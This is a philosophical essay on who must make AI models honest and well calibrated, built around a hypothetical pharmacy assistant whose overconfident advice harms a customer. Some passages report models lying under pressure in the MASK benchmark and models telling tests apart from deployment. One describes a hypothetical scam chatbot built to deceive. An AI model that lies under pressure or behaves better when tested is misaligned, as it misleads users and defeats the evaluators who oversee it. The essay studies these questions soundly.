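# Who is responsible for making AI systems honest and well calibrated

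## Honesty, calibration and the parties who shape them

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and people act on the answers. Researchers who write about the safety of these systems often ask that they be honest and well calibrated. An honest system says what it takes to be true, and a well-calibrated one sounds only as sure as its record of being right supports. Neither requirement specifies who must meet it, though several parties affect the result. A company trains the underlying model, a business offers it to customers, and somebody writes the tests that both use to judge it.

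### Tendencies and single answers

Honesty and calibration are dispositions, or stable tendencies to respond in a certain way across many situations. The stock example in philosophy is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a glass that survives a blow because it is wrapped in packing material. On the usual view, the glass is as fragile as before, and the packing only "masks" its fragility. Conversely, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but striking it will lead to its breaking if someone within earshot hates the noise enough to tear it apart.

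Both examples have counterparts in AI systems. A business can instruct its assistant to refuse all medical questions, which hides the model's habit of overclaiming about medicine without changing it. Or the business can add "please check with a pharmacist" to every reply, which makes the system look modest however confident its answers are. In both cases, the output doesn't reveal the model's underlying tendency. A single false answer also doesn't show that a system is dishonest, since honest speakers make mistakes.

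Some philosophers dispute the usual view of the packed glass. They hold that it is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. For AI, this dispute bears on whether one is describing the model alone or the model together with the instructions a business has added. The two can differ in honesty and calibration, and "the system is well calibrated" could describe either.

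Like "fragile", "honest" also leaves its conditions unstated. A system may answer a neutral question honestly but become dishonest when the user pressures it. It may also behave better in tests than in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. A good test result can therefore reflect a disposition to behave well in tests, which may not carry over to use.

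### Truth, belief and confidence

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the difference between truthfulness and honesty into two formulas, each covering every statement S that a system might make:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A system is truthful when what it says matches the world, and honest when what it says matches its own beliefs, or whatever internal states play that role. Evans and colleagues also count a system as truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods, since nobody can say very much without ever being wrong. They reserve "honest" for systems that are completely honest. A system that never says anything would meet both definitions, so they add that a truthful or honest system should also be more likely to state a truth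 when asked for it.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as the standard to enforce, because an examiner can check a statement against the world without having to work out what a machine believes. They also worry that a system rewarded for both honesty and some convenient falsehood could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. The philosopher N.G. Laskowski holds that designers should make conversational AI honest and not merely truthful, and he answers their objections at length, according to *Book Chapter*, a notice of his forthcoming work from the research group MINT.

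Measuring a model's honesty requires a workable stand-in for its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The test asks the model about a factual proposition under pressure, for example by having it draft a press statement that would read better with a false figure. It then asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. Among ten well-known models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

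Newer systems have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date. The method is also limited because it does not count evasive answers as lies, and its scenarios assume an intent to mislead without checking whether the model has one. The work does establish that a more accurate model is not necessarily more honest. In separate measurements of two small models, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8b-instruct scored higher than Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct on accuracy (about 64 per cent against 50) but lower on honesty (about 56 against 60).

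Researchers define honesty in different ways. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate, so a sincere mistake counts as a lapse of honesty. The narrower sense, which covers only whether a model states what it believes, is more useful for dividing up responsibility, because a system that lacks knowledge and one that misreports its knowledge need different fixes, perhaps by different people.

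Calibration concerns confidence. A system is well calibrated over a given population of questions if, among the answers to which it attaches confidence *p*, a share *p* is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

Suppose a system gives one hundred answers, each with 90% confidence, and seventy are right. A well-calibrated system would have got about ninety right, so this one is overconfident by twenty percentage points. No single answer shows this, because even a perfectly calibrated system would get about ten wrong. The system could become calibrated either by learning enough to get ninety right or by lowering its stated confidence to 70% without learning anything more.

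The choice of questions matters as much as the arithmetic. Suppose fifty of the hundred questions are about a shop's opening hours and fifty are about drug interactions, and the system answers all the shop questions correctly but only twenty of the drug questions. If it says "70% sure" every time, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole hundred. But it is right on only 40% of the drug questions, so it is overconfident there by thirty points. Moreover, most assistants say "certainly" or "probably" instead of giving percentages, so somebody has to decide how much confidence those words convey before anyone can measure the assistants' calibration.

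Each of these properties can occur without the other two:

- *Truthful only.* Asked neutrally, a system answers that two drugs are harmless together, but its training makes it recite the manufacturer's warning to customers. The warning is correct, so the system speaks the truth against its own belief. It does the same for many other drugs and adds "60% sure" each time, although nearly every warning is right.
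- *Honest only.* A system has learned from an outdated handbook. It repeats what it has absorbed and says "95% sure", which matches its internal confidence, and a third of its answers are wrong.
- *Calibrated only.* A system has the right answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions, but picks each reply by the toss of a coin and says "50% sure". About fifty replies are right, so its calibration is faultless. The rest are false, and the doubt it professes is a pretence.

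The truthful-only case is the least realistic. Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest too, and the system in the example counts as truthful only because someone else wrote the label.

### From training to use

A language model acquires its tendencies in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains it to predict text from a vast body of writing, and it picks up the errors in that writing along with the facts. Evans and colleagues reported that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Post-training covers whatever the developer does to the model after pretraining, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability come increasingly from post-training.

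Honesty may depend even more on design decisions and fine-tuning. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). They infer that honesty scores reflect design decisions and fine-tuning more than capabilities gained in pretraining. A correlation across five model families cannot prove this, since the companies behind them differ in many other ways, but it is evidence against the idea that scale alone will make models honest.

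The deployer then puts the model to use under its own authority. It may write instructions that the model receives with every question, or connect tools such as a product database. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how public-facing firms add prompt guidelines and safety settings to adapt a model they did not make. Some also train the model on their own data. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that a deployer who does this is acting as a developer too.

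Evaluators design tests, run them or certify the results, and may work inside or outside the developer. They influence models before they are finished. Evans and colleagues observe that developers learn from an evaluation what will count as truthful, and may use the evaluation directly as a training objective. For example, a test that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer favours models that guess.

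Developer, deployer and evaluator are roles, and one company may hold several of them. A firm that trains a model, offers it to the public as a chat service and publishes its own test results holds all three. Hopkins and colleagues also include suppliers of data and computing infrastructure, intermediaries and users in the value chain, the sequence of parties whose work goes into a system in use. Legal definitions of these roles do not always match everyday usage.

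### The pharmacy assistant

A hypothetical case illustrates the three roles. A laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it. A pharmacy chain uses the model to build a customer assistant and instructs it to sound confident, because hesitant answers send people to an already crowded counter. A test organisation ranks models by the share of questions they answer correctly. The laboratory trains its model partly to do well in that ranking, and the chain chose a model ranked near the top. A customer on blood thinners asks the assistant whether she can also take a common painkiller. It confidently tells her that the combination is safe, but it isn't, and she ends up in hospital. The assistant is wrong about drug interactions far more often than its tone suggests.

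The assistant is plainly miscalibrated on these questions, but the conversation does not show whether it is also dishonest. If the same model would have expressed doubt when asked neutrally and without the chain's instruction, then its confident tone misrepresents how sure it is, and the instruction is probably the cause. If the model would have been just as sure without the instruction, it spoke honestly, and the miscalibration comes from its training.

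### Four senses of "responsible"

People can give different answers about who was responsible for the bad advice without disagreeing, because "responsible" has several meanings. In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated these meanings with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for many deaths. The doctors in the story also thought he was responsible in the sense of having the mental capacity to answer for his actions. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues assume that people have this capacity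 and sort the other meanings into four senses for use on AI.

To be causally responsible for an outcome is to be a cause of it. Storms can be causally responsible as well as captains, and an outcome can have several causes at once. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. The chain's instruction counts as a cause if the model would have hedged without it. The ranking counts as one if it led the laboratory to train the model not to express doubt. The test can't be used to determine which cause mattered most.

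When people speak of someone's responsibilities, they usually mean duties, which can exist before anything has gone wrong. Hart called this role-responsibility, and he used "role" loosely. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. The question of who must make AI systems honest and well calibrated is about duties of this kind. In the pharmacy case, quite possibly nobody ever agreed who would check the assistant's confidence on drug interactions.

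Moral responsibility here means being open to blame afterwards. *What's my role?* (2024) describes the common view that causing an outcome is generally necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. For example, an engineer at the laboratory may have contributed to the bad advice with no way to foresee it.

Legal liability means being subject to a legal sanction, such as an order to pay compensation, and it does not always coincide with blame. *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility, where a party is legally responsible for something it did not help cause. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability, which seems to contradict this, but the two positions are consistent if the condition is that someone, such as an employee, must have caused the harm, even though the law holds someone else liable.

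Arguments go wrong when they shift from one of these senses to another. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) credits Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing how often writers had made this mistake, and complains that many kept making it. The same mistake is easy to make in the pharmacy case. Someone might argue that because the chain's instruction caused the confident tone, only the chain had a duty to check the model's calibration. Or the laboratory might argue that because it could not have foreseen this customer's question, it never had a duty to test the model on drug interactions.

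## Does a requirement on a thing imply a duty for someone?

The laboratory in the pharmacy case could make a bolder defence. It could agree that the assistant ought to be well calibrated but deny that it ever had a duty itself, because a claim about how an assistant ought to be is not a claim about what a laboratory ought to do. It would be right that the second claim doesn't follow from the first without further argument. Philosophers have worked on that argument since the 1960s, mostly with language and belief in mind.

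### Rules of criticism and rules of action

In *Language as thought and as communication* (1969), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called rules about how something ought to be "rules of criticism" and rules about what someone ought to do "rules of action". His leading example of a rule of criticism is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. People can fault a clock that strikes late, but the clock can't obey the rule the way a driver obeys a speed limit.

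The Edinburgh philosopher Matthew Chrisman (2008), in *Ought to Believe*, used the distinction to solve a puzzle. Nobody can simply decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony, even for a large reward. Yet it seems true that people ought to believe some things and disbelieve others, such as that the earth is flat. If every "ought" presupposed voluntary control, no such claim about belief could be true. Chrisman argues that "ought to believe" expresses a rule of criticism, because believing is a state that someone is in. Similarly, a doctor who says "you ought to have lower blood pressure" is talking about a state that no patient can bring about just by deciding to. Chrisman cites a similar distinction in a 1971 article by I. L. Humberstone.

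Rules of action presuppose that the people they apply to have both control and the concepts needed to follow the rules. Chrisman illustrates this with an example adapted from Sellars, in which speakers of English ought to respond to red objects in sunlight with "this is red". A beginner can't follow that as an instruction because they are still acquiring the concepts of red, object and sunlight. The beginner's teachers have those concepts and can act on the rule by training the beginner. Similarly, a developer can train a language model towards good calibration whether or not the model has the concept of calibration.

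In a later paper, *The Normative Evaluation of Belief and the Aspectual Classification of Belief*, Chrisman (2012) uses the terms "state-norms" and "action-norms" for what can more plainly be called state requirements and action requirements. He also borrows a linguistic test for whether a verb describes a state. Such verbs usually resist the "-ing" form, so we say "he is building the house" but not "he is owning the house". "The glass is being fragile" also sounds wrong, as one would expect of a disposition. "The assistant is being honest" sounds fine, but it describes how the assistant is answering at the moment, and even a habitual liar can answer honestly for an afternoon. A demand that a system be honest in the lasting sense is therefore a state requirement, even though "honest" can also describe conduct on one occasion.

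### The hospital

Sellars wrote, in a line Chrisman quotes, that the connection between the two kinds of rule "is, roughly, that ought-to-be's imply ought-to-do's." On this view, if things of some kind ought to be in a certain state, people ought to bring them into that state as far as they can, unless something more important prevents it.

The implication holds only "roughly". Chrisman reads it as what Sellars elsewhere called a material inference, which depends on what the words mean and not on the grammatical form of the sentences. For example, we can infer from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, but only because of how "east" and "west" are related. Similarly, whether a state requirement implies an action requirement depends on what the state requirement is about, so the principle can't settle a case by itself.

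Chrisman gives the example of a hospital, which should be accessible to the infirm even though a building can't choose anything. People who say this imply that the architect should design it that way, and/or that the builders should use techniques that make it accessible, and/or that the manager should correct any problems. This implication is defeasible, meaning that further facts can cancel it. For instance, nobody has to install a lift if the building is empty and awaiting demolition.

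The three parties also act at different times. The architect acts before the building exists, and the manager can act every day after it opens. A state requirement applies for as long as the thing is in use, so an entrance that met it on opening day can fail it a year later because it is full of stored beds. An AI system can likewise stop meeting a requirement when a business changes the system's instructions or customers start asking it new kinds of question.

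The "and/or" leaves open who must act. Suppose the only way into the hospital is up a flight of steps. The architect says the builders could have added a ramp, the builders say they followed the drawings, and the manager says she inherited the building. All of these statements may be true, and the requirement that the hospital be accessible is compatible with all three having to act or just one. Chrisman doesn't try to settle who must act. He needs only some link between the state of the building and what people can choose to do, which he allows may be "indirect, complicated, and perhaps even uncodifiable".

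### The argument in steps

Applied to an AI system, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The system ought to be well calibrated.
2. A genuine requirement on a thing must connect to something that an agent can choose to do.
3. The system does not choose its dispositions.
4. So some agent ought to act to make the system well calibrated.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The premises, if true, show that an agent *can* do something about the system's calibration, but not that the agent *ought* to. A passing carpenter could build the hospital a ramp, but few people would say he has a duty to. The argument needs a stronger version of premise 2, on which a genuine requirement on a thing must connect to something an agent ought to do. In *Performance normativity and here-and-now doxastic agency*, Chrisman (2017) says philosophers widely assume this stronger version. He does not claim to have proved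 it, and other philosophers reject it.

### What "ought" means in the first premise

Few people would deny that AI systems ought to be well calibrated, but they may mean different things by "ought". The word can express a prediction, as in Chrisman's example of someone who looks at the evening sky and says that it ought to rain tomorrow. An engineer who retrains a model and says the new version "ought to be better calibrated" may also be making a prediction, which doesn't imply that anyone has a duty.

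People also use "ought" to say what a thing should do to serve its purpose. Chrisman observes that in this sense a bomb ought to spread shrapnel widely, because that is what bombs are for, and he hopes nobody has a duty to help it do so. In the same sense, the pharmacy chain could say its assistant ought to sound sure of itself, since the chain built it to keep people away from the counter.

A third use is harder to tell apart from a real requirement. Chrisman borrows the notion of a "political" ought from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It applies to things that would be generally desirable although no particular agent has to bring them about. Perhaps a party ought to start early to avoid disturbing the neighbours later, but nobody in particular has to start it. Similarly, someone who says that AI ought to be honest could mean only that the world would be better if it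 were. The first premise would then be true, but the argument would still fail, because Chrisman excludes political oughts from the principle that ought-to-be's imply ought-to-do's. He offers no test for recognising political oughts, so anyone who uses the argument has to give a reason for thinking that calibration is more than desirable.

### Standards that only evaluate

The most serious objection to premise 2 is that some norms may evaluate things without prescribing anything to anyone. Chrisman (2020), in *Believing as We Ought and the Democratic Route to Knowledge*, gives the example that human intestines ought to keep their pH between 4 and 7. It would be silly to object that intestines can't choose to do this. The claim gives a standard for how well intestines are working, and it isn't normally meant as dietary advice, even though people have some influence over their intestines through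 what they eat.

Other philosophers think that the oughts of belief work like this. Richard Feldman compares them to the oughts that come with a role, such as that teachers ought to explain things clearly, and Hilary Kornblith derives them from ideals. Chrisman counts both as holding that such oughts evaluate without necessarily prescribing. In the 2020 chapter, he dislikes the idea of a norm that merely evaluates, but he finds the view attractive enough to describe his 2008 article as a defence of one version of it.

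On this view, a calibration score would show that one model is better than another, but it wouldn't imply that anyone should do anything about it. This may well be true of some systems. If a program that comments on chess games for entertainment outputs "90% sure" far too often, it has a defect, but it's hard to see who would be wrong to leave it unfixed.

Physiologists can derive the right acidity for intestines from what intestines do in the body, but the purpose of the pharmacy assistant depends on whom one asks, since the chain wants a shorter queue and the customer wants to avoid a dangerous combination of drugs. (Chrisman similarly finds the function of belief much less clear than that of the intestines.) The standard for the assistant must therefore get its support from somewhere else, most obviously from the harm that false confidence does to people who rely on it. But the risk of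 harm also gives anyone who can prevent it a reason to do so. Someone who accepts that the assistant's overconfidence is bad *because* it puts customers in hospital can hardly also claim that the standard is only for grading assistants.

With this answer, the argument holds in cases where people could get hurt, but it then depends mostly on the harm to the customer and only a little on the general principle about requirements on things.

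### Clocks and children

Even when a requirement on a thing prescribes something, it may do so only conditionally. Chrisman thinks the clock example shows only that if someone is responsible for the chimes, that person ought to do what they can to make them strike on time. The chimes in an abandoned house still ought to strike on the quarter hour, in the sense that any clock's should, but nobody has a duty to wind the clock.

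He contrasts the clock with a child who ought to be able to tie his shoes by the age of four. He thinks the child's guardians have a duty to teach him, though not everybody does. He also thinks that in some moral cases everyone has a duty. For example, people ought to feel outrage about genocide, and everyone ought to do what they can, other things being equal, to bring about that outrage.

Whether the argument about AI succeeds depends on whether calibration is more like the clock's chimes or the child's tying shoes. If it is like the chimes, the argument establishes a duty only after somebody has shown that a particular party is responsible for the system, which is the point in dispute. If it is like tying shoes, there is a duty even before anyone has worked out who has it. Chrisman recognises both possibilities and gives no general rule for sorting cases. He leans towards treating belief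 like the child's case, but grants that his main argument would still hold if belief were like the clock's.

An assistant in daily use seems closer to the child, since its mistakes affect people who had no part in making it and can't easily check it. The difference may be small in practice, because a business has chosen to offer the assistant to customers and keeps it running, so the condition "if someone is responsible" is usually met. But that is a fact about pharmacies and laboratories, and the argument needs it as an extra premise. A model that strangers still download and run after its maker has abandoned it would be a harder case.

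### How loose the link may be

Premise 2 is easiest to defend in a weak form. Chrisman says that the validity of a state requirement would come into question if it had no discernible connection to anything that people can choose. That is plausible, but he also suggests that there may be no general or straightforward way to get from norms about beliefs to norms about particular actions, although each application may still depend on some set of action requirements being valid. A laboratory could accept all of this and still not know whether it had to collect more medical data, retrain the model or just publish its error rates, so any definite duty needs a separate argument.

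In 2008 Chrisman argued that claims about what people ought to believe matter mainly because of what they imply about inquiry and instruction, such as what the believer should look up or what teachers should have taught. By 2020 he had a different worry about this view, which was that it might reduce to a theory of indirect control. According to such theories, it makes sense to tell people that they ought to be fit, even though fitness isn't an action, because they know roughly what to do to become fit. The ought about the state then seems to get its force from oughts about the actions that lead to it.

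Chrisman wants to avoid that position for two reasons. The thought "I ought to be fit" can start someone on an exercise plan, but people don't normally think "I ought to believe this" and then set about acquiring the belief. Most beliefs also arise without any investigation, as when one sees somebody walk past. *Ought to believe vs. ought to reflect* (Booth, 2023) describes a line of argument more favorable to indirect control. On this argument, people at most influence their beliefs and do not control them, so they are responsible for the acts of critical reflection through which they influence them.

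Neither of Chrisman's reasons applies well to AI. A laboratory can decide that its model ought to be better calibrated and start working on it, much as a person can take up running. A model's dispositions, even those the laboratory did not foresee, result from training it set up, so they don't arrive unbidden as beliefs do when someone looks out of a window. "Indirect control" describes the laboratory's position fairly accurately. The argument that Booth describes also suggests that the laboratory's duties would concern its choice of data, rewards and tests. A laboratory might then fulfil its duties and still produce an overconfident model, while a careless one might produce a well-calibrated model by luck.

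The collapse does cause a problem for the numbered argument, though. If the requirement on the system gets all its force from people's duties, we can't use it to prove that people have those duties. The argument can still show someone who already accepts the first premise what else they are committed to, but it won't persuade a laboratory that doubts whether anyone has such duties.

### What the system does not choose

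Today's AI systems don't seem to choose their dispositions, but that alone doesn't rule out their having duties. People don't choose most of their dispositions either. Chrisman gives the example of someone who should feel guilt for wronging another person. She can't summon the feeling at will, but the requirement still implies that she should do certain things, such as reflect on the pain she caused. It also implies duties for others. For example, her parents should have given her the capacity for guilt. A requirement on a small child implies duties only for others, because the child isn't yet responsible for what it believes.

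So the fact that a system didn't choose to be overconfident doesn't by itself show that it has no duties. Whether it has any depends on what sort of agent it is. The argument doesn't need to settle this, because the people around an AI system may have duties concerning its state whether it resembles the adult or the small child.

### When nobody knows how

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", at least where actions are concerned. If someone ought to do a thing, then they are able to do it:

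$$A \text{ ought to do } x \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ can do } x$$

The principle implies that if no laboratory can make a model that stays honest under pressure, then no laboratory has a duty to make one. Suppose every known training method produces a model that sometimes misreports what it believes. The duty in step 4 would then seem to disappear, however much users need an honest system.

The principle has well-known counterexamples. Chrisman mentions someone who ought to pick up a friend on time, although he left too late to make it, and a kleptomaniac who ought not to steal, although she can't help it. But people in general can perform or avoid these acts, and Chrisman regards such cases as a distraction when the question is about something that nobody can ever do at will. Similarly, in AI, a small firm lacking a skill that its competitors have is a different case from the whole field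 lacking the method.

Kornblith, in remarks Chrisman quotes, suggests that reasonable ideals must take account of human limits, or they could not guide anybody, but must not be fitted to each person's abilities, or nobody could fall short of them. Similarly, perfect honesty in every conversation may be too much to demand of any AI developer, but if we demanded only what a company's current methods already achieve, no company could be blamed.

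How much the principle excuses also depends on whether the requirement is calibration or honesty. Calibration has at least a crude remedy, which is to lower the system's stated confidence to match its record on the relevant questions. Honesty is harder, since even detecting a lie requires some proxy for the model's beliefs.

Where the result is out of reach, people may still have lesser duties, the most modest of which is a duty to try. Chrisman's formulas include this idea by requiring people only to do what they can, other things being equal. But "what they can" needs some external standard. A firm that employs no one who understands calibration can do very little about it, and it would be odd if the firm could avoid the duty by not hiring such people.

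That oddity points to a duty to find out. The late driver can't reach his friend in time, but he could have left earlier and is at fault for not doing so. Chrisman allows state requirements to imply past duties in this way. On this view, if someone ought to disbelieve that the earth is flat, their parents and teachers ought to have taught them that it isn't. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that can't fix its model's overconfidence about drugs today may have been wrong to skip the research that would have made a fix possible. It can almost certainly measure the problem, using a few hundred questions about drug interactions and a pharmacist to mark the answers.

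Anyone who knows about a fault can usually warn people about it. The chain could tell its customers that the assistant is wrong about drug interactions more often than its tone suggests. A warning doesn't change the underlying disposition, just as packing doesn't make a glass less fragile, so the system still isn't as it ought to be. But a warning might have led the customer on blood thinners to ask the pharmacist.

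The most demanding of the lesser duties is to refrain from release. Chrisman reports a suggestion by the philosopher Campbell Brown about teachers who can't explain things clearly. If being a teacher means that one ought to explain clearly, then incompetent teachers have a duty that they can't fulfil. But perhaps what they ought to do is make it true that *if* they teach, they explain clearly, and they can manage that by resigning. Let *O* stand for "the laboratory ought to make it the case that". The two readings for an AI system are then:

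$$\text{Narrow: } \text{the laboratory releases the system} \Rightarrow O(\text{the system is well calibrated})$$

$$\text{Wide: } O(\text{the laboratory releases the system} \Rightarrow \text{the system is well calibrated})$$

A laboratory that releases a system it can't calibrate has an excuse on the narrow reading but not on the wide one, because it could have withheld the system. The wide reading is compatible with "ought implies can", since withholding a system is nearly always possible. Withholding can also be partial. For example, the chain could let its assistant answer questions about opening hours and refer all questions about medicines to staff at the counter.

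Chrisman notes that it is open to question whether the wide reading is fully defensible. One difficulty is that a poor teacher who stays in the job still seems to owe his pupils a clear explanation, even though he could have resigned. A laboratory whose model is already in use is in a similar position. The wide reading also leaves out what people lose when a useful system is not released, a competing consideration that the clause "other things being equal" has to cover.

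The laboratory, the chain and the test organisation could all accept the numbered argument, with its repairs, and change nothing, because they would be agreeing only that somebody ought to do something about the assistant's confidence on drug interactions. The laboratory could wait for the chain to drop its instruction to sound confident, the chain could wait for a better model, and the test organisation could say that it only does the scoring. The argument gives none of them a reason to act first. It also doesn't settle whether the duty is to retrain the model, measure its errors, warn the customers or stop it answering questions about medicines. Chrisman faces the same difficulty with belief. He suggests that the duties fall on the believer's community, but he admits that this is vague and that he knows of no completely satisfactory way to explain why its members should be responsible for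 each other's beliefs.

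## Can the AI system itself bear the duty?

The laboratory, the chain and the test organisation could also agree that somebody has to act, but say that the duty belongs to the assistant, because it gave the advice and people often speak of chatbots as lying. If the assistant had its own duty to be honest and well calibrated, they might think they could stop arguing about which of them must act.

### Obligations that come from functions

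Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that AI systems have obligations. Older theories tie trustworthiness to goodwill or good character. A self-driving car presumably has neither, yet people can sensibly ask whether it is trustworthy. Simion and Kelp therefore derive obligations from functions, which a system can have without a mind.

They distinguish two kinds of function. A thing's design function is what its designer intended it to do. Its etiological function is the benefit that earlier things of the same type provided and that helps explain why such things still exist. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood. A knife has both kinds of function, since its maker meant it to cut and knives still exist because they cut. On their account, an AI system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its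 function-based obligations to perform that task. Real systems only approach this maximum, and the context determines how close a system must come to count as trustworthy.

An AI system's design function can conflict with its etiological function. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting AI whose flawed design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its design requires, but it is still malfunctioning, since such systems exist because they find tumours. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp let the etiological function override the design function.

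This gives an attractive verdict on the pharmacy assistant. The chain built it to sound confident, so it is working as designed. But if assistants of its kind exist because earlier ones gave people correct information, it ought to do the same, whatever the chain intended. Simion and Kelp similarly think the human practice of telling people things survives because it has given hearers knowledge, so it malfunctions when speakers assert what they don't know.

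However, whether assistants are obliged to be well calibrated depends on why they continue to exist. Carter (2023) claimed in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* that the ChatGPT of the time was optimised for conversational fluency, even when this made it less accurate. That isn't evidence about today's systems, but if assistants survive because customers like fluent and confident answers, then fluency is their etiological function, and they may have no obligation to be well calibrated.

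### From function to duty

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi doubts that functions create obligations. Choi imagines a human being whom a bioengineer created to navigate vehicles all her life, and who has survived because she is good at it. Her design and history give her the function of navigating, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi sees no reason to treat the AI in a satellite navigation device differently.

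Choi also considers some defences of the claim that the device has obligations. One is that the device has something like a goal of navigating well. That would make it rational for the device to navigate, but not obligatory. Another is that the device has an obligation to benefit people because its makers programmed it to do so. But that assumes that programming creates obligations, which is what needs to be proved.

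Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to their critics in *Trustworthy AI* that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. On their view, a navigation device that nobody installs in a car violates no obligation. This answers a worry about unused devices, but it doesn't help with Choi's navigator, who may be in normal conditions and still be free to change careers.

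"Ought to be the case" is also the language of a state requirement. Carter thinks it would be uncharitable to object that machines lack the psychology needed for obligations, because function-based obligations don't require any. This is a fair defence of a theory of trustworthiness, but the customer on blood thinners needs someone who can understand an obligation, decide to fulfil it and answer for a failure. If a heart can have an obligation in the same sense as a machine, then having one doesn't involve any of these abilities.

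### A system built to deceive

Criminals might build a chatbot that poses as a bank's help desk and talks people into revealing their passwords. Its design function is to deceive. If it works, other criminals will copy it, and such chatbots will continue to exist because they deceive successfully. Deceiving is then the chatbot's function in both senses, so the account seems to imply that it has an obligation to deceive.

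Carter raises a milder version of this problem with YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching and which has steered some of them towards conspiracy theories. If every function can create obligations, the recommender could be maximally trustworthy while steering people this way. Simion and Kelp could restrict the account to systems whose function is to represent the world accurately, such as the tumour detector. But then AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for writing computer programs, couldn't count as trustworthy however well it worked.

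Kelp and Simion choose the first option. They say the recommender may be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching, and that it has no obligations about conspiracy theories. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing for his boss, and who is a trustworthy gang member even though what he does is abhorrent. By the same reasoning, the criminals' chatbot is a trustworthy scam chatbot.

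They might try to avoid this by classing the chatbot as a help-desk assistant, a kind of system that exists because it informs people. But the chatbot could belong to both kinds, and they would need a reason to prefer one.

The account implies that the chatbot did what it ought to have done, even though the victim's complaint is that it deceived her. This result may be acceptable in a theory of trustworthiness, but not in a theory of who has a duty to be honest. Kelp and Simion do recognise moral norms, but they apply them to whether and how people should use AI systems, and whether people should modify them. In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) also considers the role of people, arguing that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy agents around it.

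### Can a trained system respond to norms?

Some writers think AI systems can't have duties because they can't respond to norms. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues this for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and the developer adjusts the first model so its answers score higher.

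Sarma's argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that responds to norms must treat some boundaries as fixed, so that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them.
2. It must also be able to stop at such a boundary because crossing it is impermissible, even when continuing would score higher.
3. Maximising an objective determines everything that a system trained in this way does.
4. The objective combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number, so the system will trade any of them for enough of the others. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
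5. The system never truly stops, because it just moves on to whatever output scores next highest.
6. So it can't respond to norms, and further training of the same kind won't change this.

On this view, a model that invents legal citations is working as designed, and the lawyers who trusted it made the mistake.

The third premise is the weakest. The objective governs training, but a finished model typically calculates probabilities for possible next pieces of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities, without consulting a score for accuracy or satisfaction. Sarma acknowledges the randomness but holds that the model is still on a path laid down by the reward. That doesn't follow, because a process that selects by a single number can produce things that don't maximise that number. Natural selection, for example, favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people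 who take vows of celibacy. Sarma may be right that optimisation doesn't fully explain how human agents work, but the argument also needs a reason to think that it fully explains how a trained model works.

The example with the points has a gap too. If user satisfaction can never add more than 50 points, a system that maximised the total would never give up 100 points of accuracy for it. Sarma could answer that accuracy is still just a heavy weight and not a boundary. But then the dispute is about the system's inner workings, and Sarma concedes that outside observation can't establish that a system has the right mechanism. Sarma does think observation can show that the mechanism is absent, and cites flattery and unfounded confidence as signs. But people also flatter their bosses and talk confidently about things they know nothing about, and we don't conclude that they can't respond to norms.

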